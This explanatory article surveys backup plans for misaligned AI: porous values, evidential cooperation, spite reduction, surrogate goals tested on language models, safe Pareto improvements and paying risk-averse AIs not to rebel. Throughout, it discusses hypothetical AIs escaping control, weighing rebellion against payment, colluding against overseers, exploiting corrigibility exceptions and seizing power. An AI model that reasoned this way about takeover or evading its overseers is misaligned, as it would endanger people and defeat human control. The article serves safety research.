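# Backup plans for misaligned AI: making failed alignment less catastrophic

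## The proposal and the kinds of misaligned AI it prefers

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A misaligned AI pursues other goals, which its developers may have instilled by accident and may not notice. Researchers also try to make AI corrigible, meaning that it lets the people responsible for it correct it, change it or shut it down, even when this conflicts with its goals. Backup plans for misaligned AI are steps developers can take in advance to make the result less bad if both efforts fail and a powerful AI with the wrong goals has taken power or could take it.

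Lukas Finnveden, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described such plans in January 2024 in *Project Ideas: Backup Plans & Cooperative AI*. It is the last of four articles in Forethought's series *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024), which lists projects outside alignment research that would be especially valuable if AI transforms society within about ten years. The first three articles cover governance during explosive growth, helping people reach true beliefs, and the sentience and rights of digital minds. The last also includes projects on bargaining and cooperation, which overlap considerably with the backup plans. Finnveden says few of the ideas in the series are original to him.

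Alignment may turn out to be very hard, and companies and governments may fail to agree to hold off building systems that nobody can align. If both happen, misaligned AIs will end up with power, or at least with the option of seizing it, and some of them would be much worse than others. Finnveden asks which properties people should prefer such AIs to have, and how people could realistically influence which AIs they get if their methods are too weak to make the AIs safe.

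The second question raises a worry, since a developer who could instil chosen traits in an AI would presumably have made it corrigible. Finnveden replies that corrigibility might be an unusually unnatural property for a mind to have, while other useful properties might arise fairly often under ordinary training. This is an uncertain empirical claim, and experiments discussed later bear on it. Finnveden also expects all of these schemes to be significantly worse than building aligned, corrigible AI.

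### Better dealings with other powerful actors

Finnveden sorts the desirable properties into three groups. The first contains properties that improve an AI's dealings with actors of comparable power, leaving the other party better off by its own standards, ideally through deals in which the AI gives up little. The other party could be humanity. There may be a period in which misaligned AIs have escaped control and have a credible chance of taking over, but humanity, perhaps with the help of safer AI tools, could still prevent it. A settlement could then leave both sides better off than a war. The other party could also be another misaligned AI on Earth, though Finnveden thinks the reasons to care about its values are weaker. There may also be alien civilizations, some fraction of which could have values close to human ones.

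He names four candidate dispositions. One is a lack of spite, meaning the AI does not value frustrating others' preferences for its own sake. Another is diminishing returns to resources, so that each further unit of money or compute is worth less to the AI than the one before. The other two, the AI's decision theory and what he calls porous values, need more explanation.

A decision theory is a rule for choosing between actions. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they bring about. Evidential decision theory ranks them by what the agent should expect to be true, given that it has chosen them. The two come apart when somebody else reasons in a similar way. Take two civilizations too far apart ever to exchange a signal, each of which cares a little about what happens in the other's region. Each can keep a resource worth 1 to itself, or turn it into something worth 3 to the other. A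 causal decision theorist keeps the resource: nothing it does can affect the other side, and keeping is better by 1 whatever the other side does. Now suppose the two reason so similarly that, if one gives, there is an 80% chance that the other gives too, and if one keeps, only a 20% chance. For an evidential decision theorist, giving has an expected value of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, and keeping has 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. It gives. (With these payoffs, giving wins whenever the gap between the two probabilities exceeds one third.)

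Stuart Armstrong argues in *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) that any agent in such a situation would be foolish to cooperate with a causal decision theorist, who would not cooperate in return. So an AI that follows causal decision theory would neither offer these trades nor be offered them.

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) applies the same reasoning on the scale of the universe. Treutlein (2023) sets out the argument in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. The universe is probably vast or infinite, so it probably contains many agents who reason much as humans do. Some of them have different goals, and spending more resources on a goal in one place often brings diminishing returns, which leaves room for trade. The agents can't communicate or enforce a deal, but evidential decision theory, functional decision theory and some variants of causal decision theory can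 still recommend taking the others' preferences into account. Decision theories therefore don't split cleanly into those that recommend cooperation and those that don't.

With very many agents, what an agent does for itself in its own region becomes negligible in the sum. For two value systems, Treutlein's condition for a worthwhile compromise then amounts to

$$p_{\text{other}} \times \text{gain} \;\geq\; p_{\text{same}} \times \text{loss}$$

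Here $p_{\text{other}}$ is the probability that a distant agent holds the other values, and $p_{\text{same}}$ is the probability that it shares one's own. The gain is what cooperation from an agent with the other values adds, as measured by one's own values. The loss is what an agent with one's own values gives up by compromising. If every distant agent shares one's values, there is nobody to trade with. In Treutlein's toy models, the gains shrink as the probability assigned to the other type falls. They shrink roughly with the square of that probability if value grows as the square root of resources, and more slowly if value grows as the logarithm of resources.

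All this makes ECL an unreliable basis for a backup plan. Treutlein does not resolve how the parties would settle on one compromise out of many, and warns that promoting ECL could make other risks from advanced AI worse. (One plausible route is that AIs able to cooperate without communicating would also find it easier to collude against the people overseeing them.) No large research effort is under way to settle these matters. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where some of the work on ECL began, does not currently count it among its research priorities, according to its *Overview* of the subject.

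The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed porous values in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014). He compares such a value to a sponge, which occupies a lot of space but leaves room in it for other things. His example is an AI that wants at least one "cookie" to exist in each Hubble volume (a region about the size of the observable universe), where a cookie is something that takes very few resources to make, such as a particular one-megabyte file. The AI cannot reach the other regions, but superintelligences that live there could satisfy it using almost none of their resources, and in return get some influence over what it does in its own region. They would have to do this through acausal trade, a bargain in which each side works out what the other would accept without any contact. If a few of them cared about the biological species that build AIs, they could use their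 influence to benefit humans.

Bostrom suggests mixing a little porosity into an AI's goals as insurance. Let $U_1$ be the main goal, $U_2$ the fraction of alien AIs that have built a cookie, and $\gamma$ a weight. The AI then maximizes approximately

$$U = U_1(1 + \gamma U_2)$$

Suppose the main goal comes out badly wrong, and the AI wants only paperclips and has $10^{11}$ galaxies to make them from. With $\gamma = 0.1$, persuading 1% of alien AIs to build a cookie multiplies its utility by 1.001, so it would pay up to about $10^{8}$ galaxies for that. Say the alien AIs capture 1% of this surplus, 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and those values carry 1% of the weight in their decisions. Humans would still get a hundred galaxies. (Bostrom prints $10^{9}$ and a thousand, ten times what his formula gives, but the point survives the slip.)

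The obstacles are mostly practical. Programmers must be able to specify the cookie and a distant superintelligence must be able to guess it, but a civilization at the human level should not stumble on it. The AI may also have almost no reason to trade. If only one Hubble volume in $10^{200}$ contains a superintelligence, nothing anyone does will much change how fully a goal defined over all Hubble volumes is achieved. Bostrom presents the scheme as a second-best option in case nobody works out in time how to give an AI good values directly.

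### AIs that humans might have reason to empower

So far, the aim of shaping the AI has been to protect whoever deals with it. Finnveden's next group covers AIs whose success might be valuable, morally or for reasons of decision theory. His main example is a scheme by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, from the essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI.

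The scheme goes like this:

1. Developers simulate an Earth-like world, restarting as often as they need to, until evolution produces a civilization slightly less advanced than their own.
2. They work out what that civilization would do in their position, unsure whether it could align its own AI and able to hand its world to aliens that it had simulated.
3. The civilization passes if it would hand over control, but only to aliens who would themselves pass.
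4. The developers show a civilization that passes the real world and give it the keys.

If every civilization did this, the cooperative ones would in effect swap worlds, which Christiano thinks is much better than each facing a 10% risk of extinction. The test in the third step stops uncooperative civilizations from exploiting them by keeping their own world and taking another. Willingness to hand over a world is not enough, because a civilization that would give its world to anyone is no better a successor than one chosen at random.

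Finnveden distinguishes two arguments for empowering an AI that passes. The moral argument is the golden rule, since the simulated civilization is in the same position as its makers, who would want the same treatment. The pragmatic argument is that the makers might themselves be inside such a simulation, in which case they would get out by cooperating.

Christiano calls the plan "completely insane" and a hopeless way to actually build an AI. A simulated civilization on the verge of building AI would be running enormous simulations of its own, so its makers could not simply run it and watch what it chose. They would have to predict its choice from evidence that takes less computation to get, and predicting alien politics may be about as hard as alignment. The scheme does support the weaker claim that some unaligned AIs would be acceptable successors. Pressed for a number, Christiano guessed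 that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms could recover 25% of the expected value lost by building them, and added that more thought might move this to 0% or above 90%. He would still strongly prefer aligned AI, because it lets people keep thinking before they do anything irreversible. Finnveden considers the idea incredibly complicated but thinks it might be worth analyzing further.

He mentions a variant that needs no simulation. If ECL gives humans a reason to benefit distant AIs that also practise ECL, it might be worth making Earth's AIs closer in values to those AIs, or better at serving them. This variant is subject to every uncertainty about ECL, and also to uncertainty about what the distant AIs want, which nobody knows.

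Finnveden is sceptical of the more natural idea of giving the AI human values, or some of them. Human values look complex, and he does not see how developers could transfer a significant share of them without also having the skill to make the AI corrigible or otherwise safe, in which case they would not need the backup plan. The attempt also raises the risk of a near miss, in which an AI with almost the right values does more harm than one whose values have nothing to do with people. An AI that cares about conscious beings but gets one thing wrong might fill the universe with them, whereas a paperclip maximizer has no particular use for them. The simplest case is a flipped sign, such as writing "approve" instead of "disapprove" in an instruction to a powerful and obedient system. OpenAI researchers once accidentally flipped a sign while fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, though it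 is unclear how far such a mistake could scale.

### A small utopia

Finnveden's last group requires much less of the AI, which takes most of the universe for its own ends but leaves humans a small utopia instead of killing them. An AI that cares more or less impartially about resources everywhere would give up almost nothing by doing this, because the solar system is a negligible fraction of what it could reach. Finnveden thinks that it could also run a surveillance system, using few resources, that stopped humans from competing with it without interfering much with their happiness. The argument is weaker for an AI with local concerns, since humans would be a major obstacle to one that cares a lot about what happens on Earth in the next few years.

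Finnveden thinks it reasonably likely that humans would survive on these terms because of trade with distant civilizations. A civilization that controls its own region may place some value on humans being left alone. It could compensate Earth's AI only by doing something the AI values in a place the AI will never reach. The earlier dispositions matter here because the AI has to be willing to make such trades, and it should not actively want to harm humans, or it would demand too much in return for leaving them alone. If trade falls through, human survival would depend on the AI having some intrinsic concern for humans getting what they want, by their own lights.

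That concern might come from training or be a response to how humans behaved. An AI that has absorbed a sense of justice could be better disposed to people who took the welfare of digital minds seriously when humans held power. Nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would have such a sense. But treating digital minds well, unlike most of the other proposals, would be worth doing anyway if they can be harmed.

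Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued in 2024, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, that an AI would not spare Earth merely because it would lose little by doing so. It would have to care at least slightly. Earth intercepts about $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$ of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault will not give you $77 unless he wants to, even though he would never miss it. Yudkowsky also dismisses trade with humans, which he compares to planning to get the $77 by selling Arnault one Oreo cookie that he can buy for less elsewhere.

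The analogy is sound, but it does not apply to Finnveden's distant civilizations, because the AI could not get what they offer from anyone else or take it by force. Trade with them could fail for other reasons, for example if the civilizations that keep control of their own AIs, and so have something to trade, are too few.

Christiano does not really disagree with Yudkowsky about the role of the resources an AI would give up by sparing humanity. In a reply to Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, under Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI something like a billionth to a trillionth more resources. He argued that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh so small a gain, so people should be arguing about that preference. He put the chance that an AI takeover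 involves billions of deaths at around 50%, with conflict and runaway industrialization as possible causes.

Christiano makes his case for a tiny preference in another exchange with Soares. He argues that humans, the only available example of highly intelligent minds, spend well over a millionth of their resources on the preferences of weak creatures they happen to live alongside. Evolution was not aimed at producing this. The incentives on AI systems look, if anything, more favourable, because developers train them to imitate humans and reward them for being kind, or at least for seeming kind. A mind with many messy preferences also has many chances for one of them to be kind. Christiano accepts that evolution shaped human kindness while humans were still fairly dim, whereas developers keep optimizing an AI as it gets smarter, which could remove its kindness if kindness were a handicap in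 training.

Soares's main objection is that an AI with such concern could "satisfy the preferences" of a weak creature in a great many ways, most of which would not give that creature a good life. For example, it might grant people's wishes before they were wise enough to wish safely. Christiano replied that ordinary kindness is less fragile than that, because if the creatures you are trying to help hate your way of helping, you try another. Soares then conceded at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that an AI with more or less random drives would keep humans around but warp them to suit its own preferences, an outcome well short of the small utopia.

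Yudkowsky and Soares extended this argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that an AI would pick up a preference for "free people getting what they want" just because the idea occurs in its training data. Even if it did, and spent a billionth of the universe on it, its other preferences would influence how it acted on this one. Humans who want to conserve nature would probably remove the parasites if they could, and an AI that wanted to conserve humans would probably make changes too. It might freeze society at the moral standards of the 2020s, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. They also imagine an AI with every human value except the love of novelty, which would repeat the same "best" day forever.

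These examples show that slight concern can go wrong in many ways, but not how likely each way is. They also do not answer Christiano's point that kindness in humans, the only species in which anyone has observed it, usually includes asking the recipient. But humans are a single data point, and they share most of their values with the people judging them. The dispute at least narrows down what to aim for when shaping a misaligned AI, since more interest in humans is not automatically better and some kinds would be worse than indifference. Respect for what people want "by their own lights", in Finnveden's wording, would help, but the two sides disagree about whether that is a simple trait or a complicated one.

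In 2024 Chi Nguyen, who also works on ECL, published a longer version of the list that adds "fussiness", roughly how hard an agent's preferences are to satisfy. An unfussy AI should be easier to live alongside, but Nguyen points out that unfussy values are not quite the same as porous ones. An AI that cares only about what happens to itself is hard for distant agents to harm and equally hard for them to trade with. Nguyen also suggests a less ambitious use for research on AI personalities, which is to select against the worst traits, such as spite.

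## Reducing spite and redirecting threats

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) counts an agent as spiteful even if it values frustrating others only under some conditions. An agent with generalized spite values frustrating anybody. A vengeful agent values harming those it believes have wronged it or broken a norm. Spite can also be aimed at a particular group. Humans rarely show generalized spite, but the desire for revenge is ubiquitous, and hatred of outsiders seems to have played a large role in genocides. If AIs resemble people in this respect, conditional spite is the kind to worry about, and an AI could look harmless until it believed someone had wronged it.

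### How spite makes conflict worse

Spite could lead directly to catastrophe, because an AI that values harming others may do so even when it has nothing else to gain, such as after it has won. Spite could also make powerful agents more likely to fight wars that badly damage both sides. A spiteful agent is less deterred by the destruction, since its opponent suffers too, and it values victory more, since its opponent ends up with less.

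Here is an illustration with made-up numbers. Two equally strong parties have to divide 1 unit of resources. War destroys 0.4, and each has an even chance of taking the remaining 0.6. Each party values its own share minus $s$ times the other's share, so $s$ measures how spiteful it is. War is then worth $0.3 - 0.3s$ to each of them, and a peaceful share of $x$ is worth $x - s(1-x)$. A party does at least as well from peace as from war if

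$$x \;\geq\; \frac{0.3 + 0.7s}{1+s}$$

With $s = 0$, both sides prefer any split that gives each at least 0.30 to war. With $s = 0.5$, the minimum rises to about 0.43. With $s = 1$, it is 0.50, so only an equal split remains, and even that is no better than war for either side. A narrower range makes war more likely because real parties don't know each other's limits. A party that demands 0.6 still gets a deal from an opponent without spite, but gets a war if the opponent has $s = 0.5$.

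(Spite doesn't have to raise the expected cost of conflict, as Macé and colleagues point out. In the example, two parties with $s = 0.5$ who know each other's limits still have deals that both prefer to fighting.)

If every AI in such a war ignores human preferences, people may have little at stake in how the AIs divide things up. Humans lose more if one side is humanity, as in the standoff Finnveden describes, or an AI that is at least partly aligned. Spite could also stop aligned AIs from allying with each other to deter misaligned ones.

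Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because agents generally try to preserve their preferences but may revise a bargaining tactic whenever they find a better one. If developers could keep spite out of an AI's preferences early in training, the effect might last. But it is unclear how far early training determines the goals that a misaligned AI ends up with, and the three authors say they are not confident that it can be done.

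### How training might select for spite

Spite can benefit the spiteful party. Suppose only one party in the example has $s = 0.5$. It refuses anything below 0.43, while the other still accepts 0.30. If they settle halfway between their limits, the spiteful party gets about 0.57 without fighting. Training that rewards an agent for what it obtains could therefore favour spite as a commitment device, because others give way when they believe the agent will accept the losses of a conflict.

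Economists have studied this mechanism in models where agents pursue their own preferences and evolution selects among those preferences. It tends to appear in games like Chicken, where each player gains less from aggression the more likely the other is to be aggressive. It also requires that others can observe an agent's preferences, since a commitment can't deter people who don't know about it. Macé and colleagues suggest removing games with this structure from the training data.

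Spite can also be a proxy for reward, regardless of what others believe about the agent. If developers run several agents together and keep the one with the highest score, an agent can win by raising its own score or by lowering everyone else's, so an agent that likes to see others do badly will do well. Developers can remedy this by selecting on absolute scores. They could also replace zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, with other tasks that teach the same skills. That isn't always possible, because some alignment methods are themselves zero-sum, such as debate, in which two AIs argue against each other in front of a judge.

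Imitation is probably the most direct way for language models to become spiteful, since they learn from human text first. People often retaliate when it does them no good, as when players in economic games take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. Negotiators also tend to overestimate how far their interests conflict. A model trained to reproduce such behaviour may also learn the motive. Developers can tell the people who write demonstrations what to do in situations involving several parties, and can filter spiteful examples out of the data.

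Finally, an AI may generalize badly from training that contained little or no pressure towards spite. For example, agents may learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If the threat deters every betrayal, no agent ever carries out the punishment, so training never corrects it if it is too harsh. The first betrayal could then trigger a punishment much harsher than deterrence required. To catch this, developers would have to search for inputs that provoke conflict and penalize spiteful responses to them. They could also reward agents for benefiting others, which would offset some of the pressure towards spite from the other sources.

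These are hypotheses from game theory and human psychology, and Macé and colleagues did not test them on AI systems. Several of the remedies look easy to adopt, so a company might agree to stop selecting agents on relative scores even if it thinks the risk is small, though it would still want to see that its models remained as capable. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since begun experiments on how spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness emerge in language models.

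### Deterrence and worse deals

If spite helps an AI get better deals, removing it should lead to worse ones. In the example, an AI with no spite that faces a rival with $s = 0.5$ gets 0.43 instead of half. This would be bad for humans if the AI shared their values and the rival did not.

Macé and colleagues think this effect is relatively small. The rival may not know what determined the AI's preferences, or may have committed itself to a bargaining position that doesn't depend on them. They add that removing spite matters most when alignment has failed, and then the AI that gets the worse deal is probably misaligned anyway. That last reply is harder to rely on, since developers must choose the training before they know whether alignment will succeed. But an aligned AI that needs to look tough could adopt a tough policy for strategic reasons, without valuing anybody's suffering. Overall,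 Macé and colleagues consider reducing spite only "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative".

From the outside, however, a tough policy looks a lot like spite. People want AIs to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, because an agent that never punishes is easy to exploit, but they don't want an AI to punish because it likes hurting the offender. Finnveden is a little more permissive. He allows that a mild desire for retribution could be acceptable or even good, provided it discourages bad behaviour and still de-escalates, but he would at least want to avoid the extreme forms.

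One could test whether an AI is vengeful or cares only about deterrence by offering it a chance to punish somebody at a loss to itself, when nobody else will find out and the two will never meet again. A vengeful agent would punish, but so might one that cares only about deterrence. Although punishing would apparently deter nobody in this case, the agent might follow the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance, and being known to punish regardless may be what deters people. Macé and colleagues think that such a policy might be desirable in principle, though hard to train.

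Asking the AI for its reasons may not settle the matter either. People cite deterrence when asked to justify revenge, but when deciding how severely to punish, they pay more attention to whether the punishment matches the offence than to whether it prevents future ones. Macé and colleagues hope that researchers could use alignment tools to examine the reasoning behind a punishment, and they regard finding a good test for spite as one of the problems to solve before anyone can develop good interventions.

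### Surrogate goals

Even agents without spite can fail to agree, and Finnveden's article for Forethought describes cooperative AI projects that address this problem. One is to develop AI that helps people negotiate, which might find acceptable deals among more parties and options than human negotiators can handle. It might also make more proposals, since a side could dismiss an embarrassing offer as an error by its AI. But there are limits to what this can achieve. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) cites Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 result that bargaining under partial information has no solution that is both efficient and gives everyone an incentive to be honest.

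Surrogate goals are meant for cases where bargaining fails and someone carries out a threat. Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann named them in 2017.

Suppose an AI negotiates for a small-business owner who is running a political campaign. An opponent threatens to spend \$100 on advertisements attacking the business unless the AI suspends the campaign. The owner then gives the AI an additional goal, which is to object to the opponent burning \$100 of his own money exactly as much as it objects to him spending \$100 on the advertisements. The opponent can now threaten to burn the money instead, and the AI is just as likely to give in. If it refuses and he carries out the threat, he loses the same \$100, but the business is unharmed.

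Surrogate goals are meant to make failed threats harmless. They don't prevent extortion, since the owner may still lose whatever the AI concedes. They matter for backup plans because an AI that cares about people gives its enemies a reason to threaten people. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) gives the example of an AI that has learned human preferences and faces an opponent able to kill humans. Baumann would rather the opponent threaten to make a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across.

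Several things have to go right:

- The opponent has to believe in the new goal. If he takes it for a bluff, he will threaten the business as before, which is no worse than if the owner had done nothing. An agent that has adopted a surrogate goal also has a reason to hide it, since revealing it invites threats, so Baumann recommends announcing the change beforehand. AIs may find this easier than humans do, because an opponent might be able to verify an AI's goals by simulating it.
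- The goal should not affect anything else. An AI that tried to stop every banknote from burning would waste its owner's resources. Platinum spheres of that size almost never occur, and Baumann also suggests a goal that becomes active only in response to a threat. That in turn requires a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary offers to trade, which is difficult.
- Threats should become neither more nor less attractive. If they pay better, there will be more of them. If they pay worse, opponents may punish the AI for adopting the surrogate goal, and they would aim the punishment at what it originally cared about.

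The opponent in the example has no particular reason to switch, because both threats cost him the same. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk therefore allows the AI to care slightly more about the surrogate. If burning \$95 is as persuasive as \$100 of advertising, he will prefer to burn money, but this also makes threats slightly cheaper.

Yudkowsky, who independently had a similar idea, doubted that a surrogate goal would be stable. Once the AI really cares about platinum spheres, it would have the same reason to protect them with another surrogate goal, or to delete the goal so that nobody can use it. Baumann replies that the AI could commit itself to keeping the modified goals, but admits that it is unclear how to implement this. Finnveden's list of projects includes testing whether language models keep a surrogate goal when they design their successors.

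### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as before, whatever they would otherwise have done. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, treat it as a transformation $f$ of the parties' strategies. If $p$ is the combination of strategies they would have used and $u_i$ is the payoff to party $i$, then

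$$u_i(f(p)) \;\geq\; u_i(p) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and every } p$$

The improvement is safe because it holds for every $p$, so nobody has to predict how the bargaining will go or agree on a fair split. With a surrogate goal, $f$ replaces the harmful threat with a harmless one and leaves the demands and the chance of giving in (almost) unchanged.

The parties could also make the same demands as before but agree to honour the result of a simulated war if talks fail. In the earlier example, each party would then have an even chance of winning the whole unit rather than what a real war leaves, which raises its expected share from 0.3 to 0.5. Each party values this change at $0.2(1-s)$, which shrinks as the parties become more spiteful and reaches zero at $s = 1$. If $s$ is above 1, they prefer the real war. Reducing spite therefore also makes such an agreement easier to reach.

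A misaligned AI stands to gain from such an agreement as much as anybody, and the Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, though it does not consider this certain enough to rely on. An agent that expects failed talks to do little harm may demand more, much as insurance can make people careless, so the other party might refuse to take part. The parties might also insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to take part and none ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. These assumptions include that the agents choose independently and can verify how each other's commitments would have responded to different commitments.

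Developers could also rule out these agreements by accident. The Center gives the example of a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed all humans, no one could give that approval, so the surviving AIs could no longer adopt surrogate goals. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to reach a human, and thinks the added risk would be minimal. But developers may hesitate to add this exception to a rule meant to keep the AI corrigible, since a misaligned AI would have a reason to decide that the exception applied.

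### An experiment with language models

In April 2026, a team partly funded by the Center on Long-Term Risk published what it believes is the first experimental work on surrogate goals. The researchers had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios, then reviewed and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours. Each scenario also had a version in which the threatener says it will burn its own money, and one with a pointless threat, such as spending money on pineapple pizzas. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, had to advise the target whether to give in.

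The team compared four methods:

1. A single prompt explains the surrogate goal and tells the model to act on it.
2. Fine-tuning trains the model on examples of the desired responses.
3. A three-step procedure has a model detect a threat to burn money, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version.
4. The last method is the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

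A method succeeds if the model gives in to the threat of burning money as often as it originally gave in to the corresponding ordinary threat. Fine-tuning came closest, the three-step procedure was close behind, and the single prompt did much worse. This ranking held across the models. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also changed responses to ordinary threats so little that the estimated difference was below zero after correcting for sampling noise.

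The methods differed more in their side effects. The team wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, so the model should behave as it did before. Under the three-step procedure, its behaviour shifted by at most 1–5%, depending on the model. With the single prompt, the shift was slightly over 5%, rising to more than 10% when the model could not reason in writing before it answered. With fine-tuning, it was about 9%. The single prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused more often, but did not lower GPT-4's scores. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on these tests. The team concluded that the three-step procedure was best overall.

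There are three reasons to be cautious about these results. The fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, which was several generations old by the time the results appeared. The three-step procedure also worked poorly with that model, which refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable responses. Finally, the researchers had to write long instructions to get sensible behaviour to start with, because some models otherwise never gave in to threats and others gave in to pointless ones about as often as to real ones.

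The scenarios also fixed which threat the opponent made, so the experiment shows that a model can respond to a surrogate threat as intended, but not that an opponent would choose to make one. A further problem for backup plans is that the three-step procedure consists of instructions and software around the model, which somebody has to keep running. A misaligned AI that had escaped control could drop the procedure unless it saw that the surrogate goal was in its interest. Fine-tuning changes the model itself and might last longer, but the team trained and tested the model on the same kind of short scenario, and the model was trying to help its user.

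## Diminishing returns to resources and paying an AI to cooperate

Surrogate goals limit the damage when bargaining fails. Finnveden also lists diminishing returns to resources, a disposition that might keep a misaligned AI from starting a fight at all, because an AI that gets little value from extra resources has little to gain from overthrowing humans.

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill make the fullest case for this in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They suggest that AI companies train their AIs to be risk-averse in resources such as money and compute, so that an AI would rather have \$40 for sure than an even chance of \$100 or nothing. The companies would then pay the AIs for their work and let them spend the money more or less as they like, after some vetting. The AI doesn't have to value money for its own sake, because it can use the money to buy what it does value, such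 as paperclips.

Without pay, such an AI has little to lose by rebelling. If it openly started making paperclips, its developers would modify it or shut it down, so rebellion is its only hope of making many. Payment would give it something to lose, but a risk-neutral AI, which values twice the resources exactly twice as much, would require an absurdly large payment. Suppose it thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. Rebelling is then worth as much to it as owning half the universe for certain, so developers would have to offer more than half. If it also thought there was only a 51% chance that they would keep their word, they would have to offer about 98%. An AI that received so much could soon seize the rest, and it probably wouldn't believe the offer anyway.

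### The smallest payment that works

Thornley and MacAskill recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which means a utility function of the form

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

Here $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and $\alpha$ measures how risk-averse it is. Utility rises from 0 toward a limit of 1 as wealth grows. With $\alpha = 0.01$, \$500 gives the AI a utility of 0.993, so gaining the rest of the universe would add less than 0.007.

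Let $p$ be the chance, in the AI's estimation, that a rebellion succeeds, and $q$ the chance that humans pay what they promised. Assume that failure leaves the AI with nothing and that success brings practically unlimited wealth. Rebelling then has an expected utility of $p$. Cooperating for a payment of $x$ has an expected utility of $q(1 - e^{-\alpha x})$. The AI cooperates if the second is larger, which means

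$$e^{-\alpha x} < 1 - \frac{p}{q} \quad\text{or}\quad x > -\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(1 - \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

This has a solution only if $q$ is greater than $p$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $p = 0.50$ and $q = 0.51$, the payment is about \$394. An AI that discounts future income at 10% a year would value a wage of roughly 10 cents a day at the same amount. If the AI produces 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, that wage is about 0.1% of what the leading companies charged for that many tokens from their best models in 2026.

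The payment stays small whether the gap between $p$ and $q$ is wide or narrow. It falls to about \$81 if $q$ rises to 0.90, and rises only to about \$622 if $q$ drops to 0.501. Developers could therefore pay many times the minimum, in case they have misjudged the AI's attitude to risk or its chances of winning. Thornley and MacAskill also recommend paying every running copy of the AI, since nobody knows whether one copy would care about money that goes to another. If the AIs turn out to be aligned, they will probably spend the money on things people value.

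Other kinds of risk aversion would be less safe. If utility has no upper limit, some prize is always large enough to justify rebelling. Many risk-averse agents also become bolder as they get richer, but a CARA agent doesn't. Existing wealth $w_0$ only multiplies $e^{-\alpha x}$ by the constant $e^{-\alpha w_0}$, which leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged, so an AI that saved its wages would be as cautious as before.

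Too much risk aversion can also replace the danger of takeover with a danger of petty crime. Suppose an AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of \$394, or steal \$10 with a 99% chance of success. With $\alpha = 0.01$ it cooperates. Once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.07, it prefers to steal, because \$10 already gives it most of the value it could get from any amount of money, and the theft is more likely to succeed than cooperation is to pay out.

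There is much more room for error in the other direction. With $\alpha = 0.000001$, the AI is almost risk-neutral about small sums and roughly indifferent between \$1,000 for sure and an even chance of \$2,001 or nothing. The payment that prevents a rebellion is then about \$3.9 million, or around \$1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for the labour of a superintelligence. So training doesn't have to hit a precise value of $\alpha$, but the risk aversion it instils must carry over from small gambles to a real chance of world domination. Zhang, Okoroafor, Maltbie and colleagues (2026) have begun to test this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*.

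### Reasons to rebel anyway

No payment works on an AI that is more confident of taking over than of being paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept this and focus on earlier, weaker AIs, which might include the same AI earlier in its training. Such an AI would have to worry that an apparent opportunity to take over was a test. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025), in *Making deals with early schemers*, also expect an AI that is strong enough to take over to refuse a deal, whereas a scheming AI that is too weak may have no better option. It could, for example, sell evidence of its own misalignment, point out security holes, or do the safety research needed to align its successors. But if capabilities jump suddenly, there may be little time between when deals become necessary and when they stop working.

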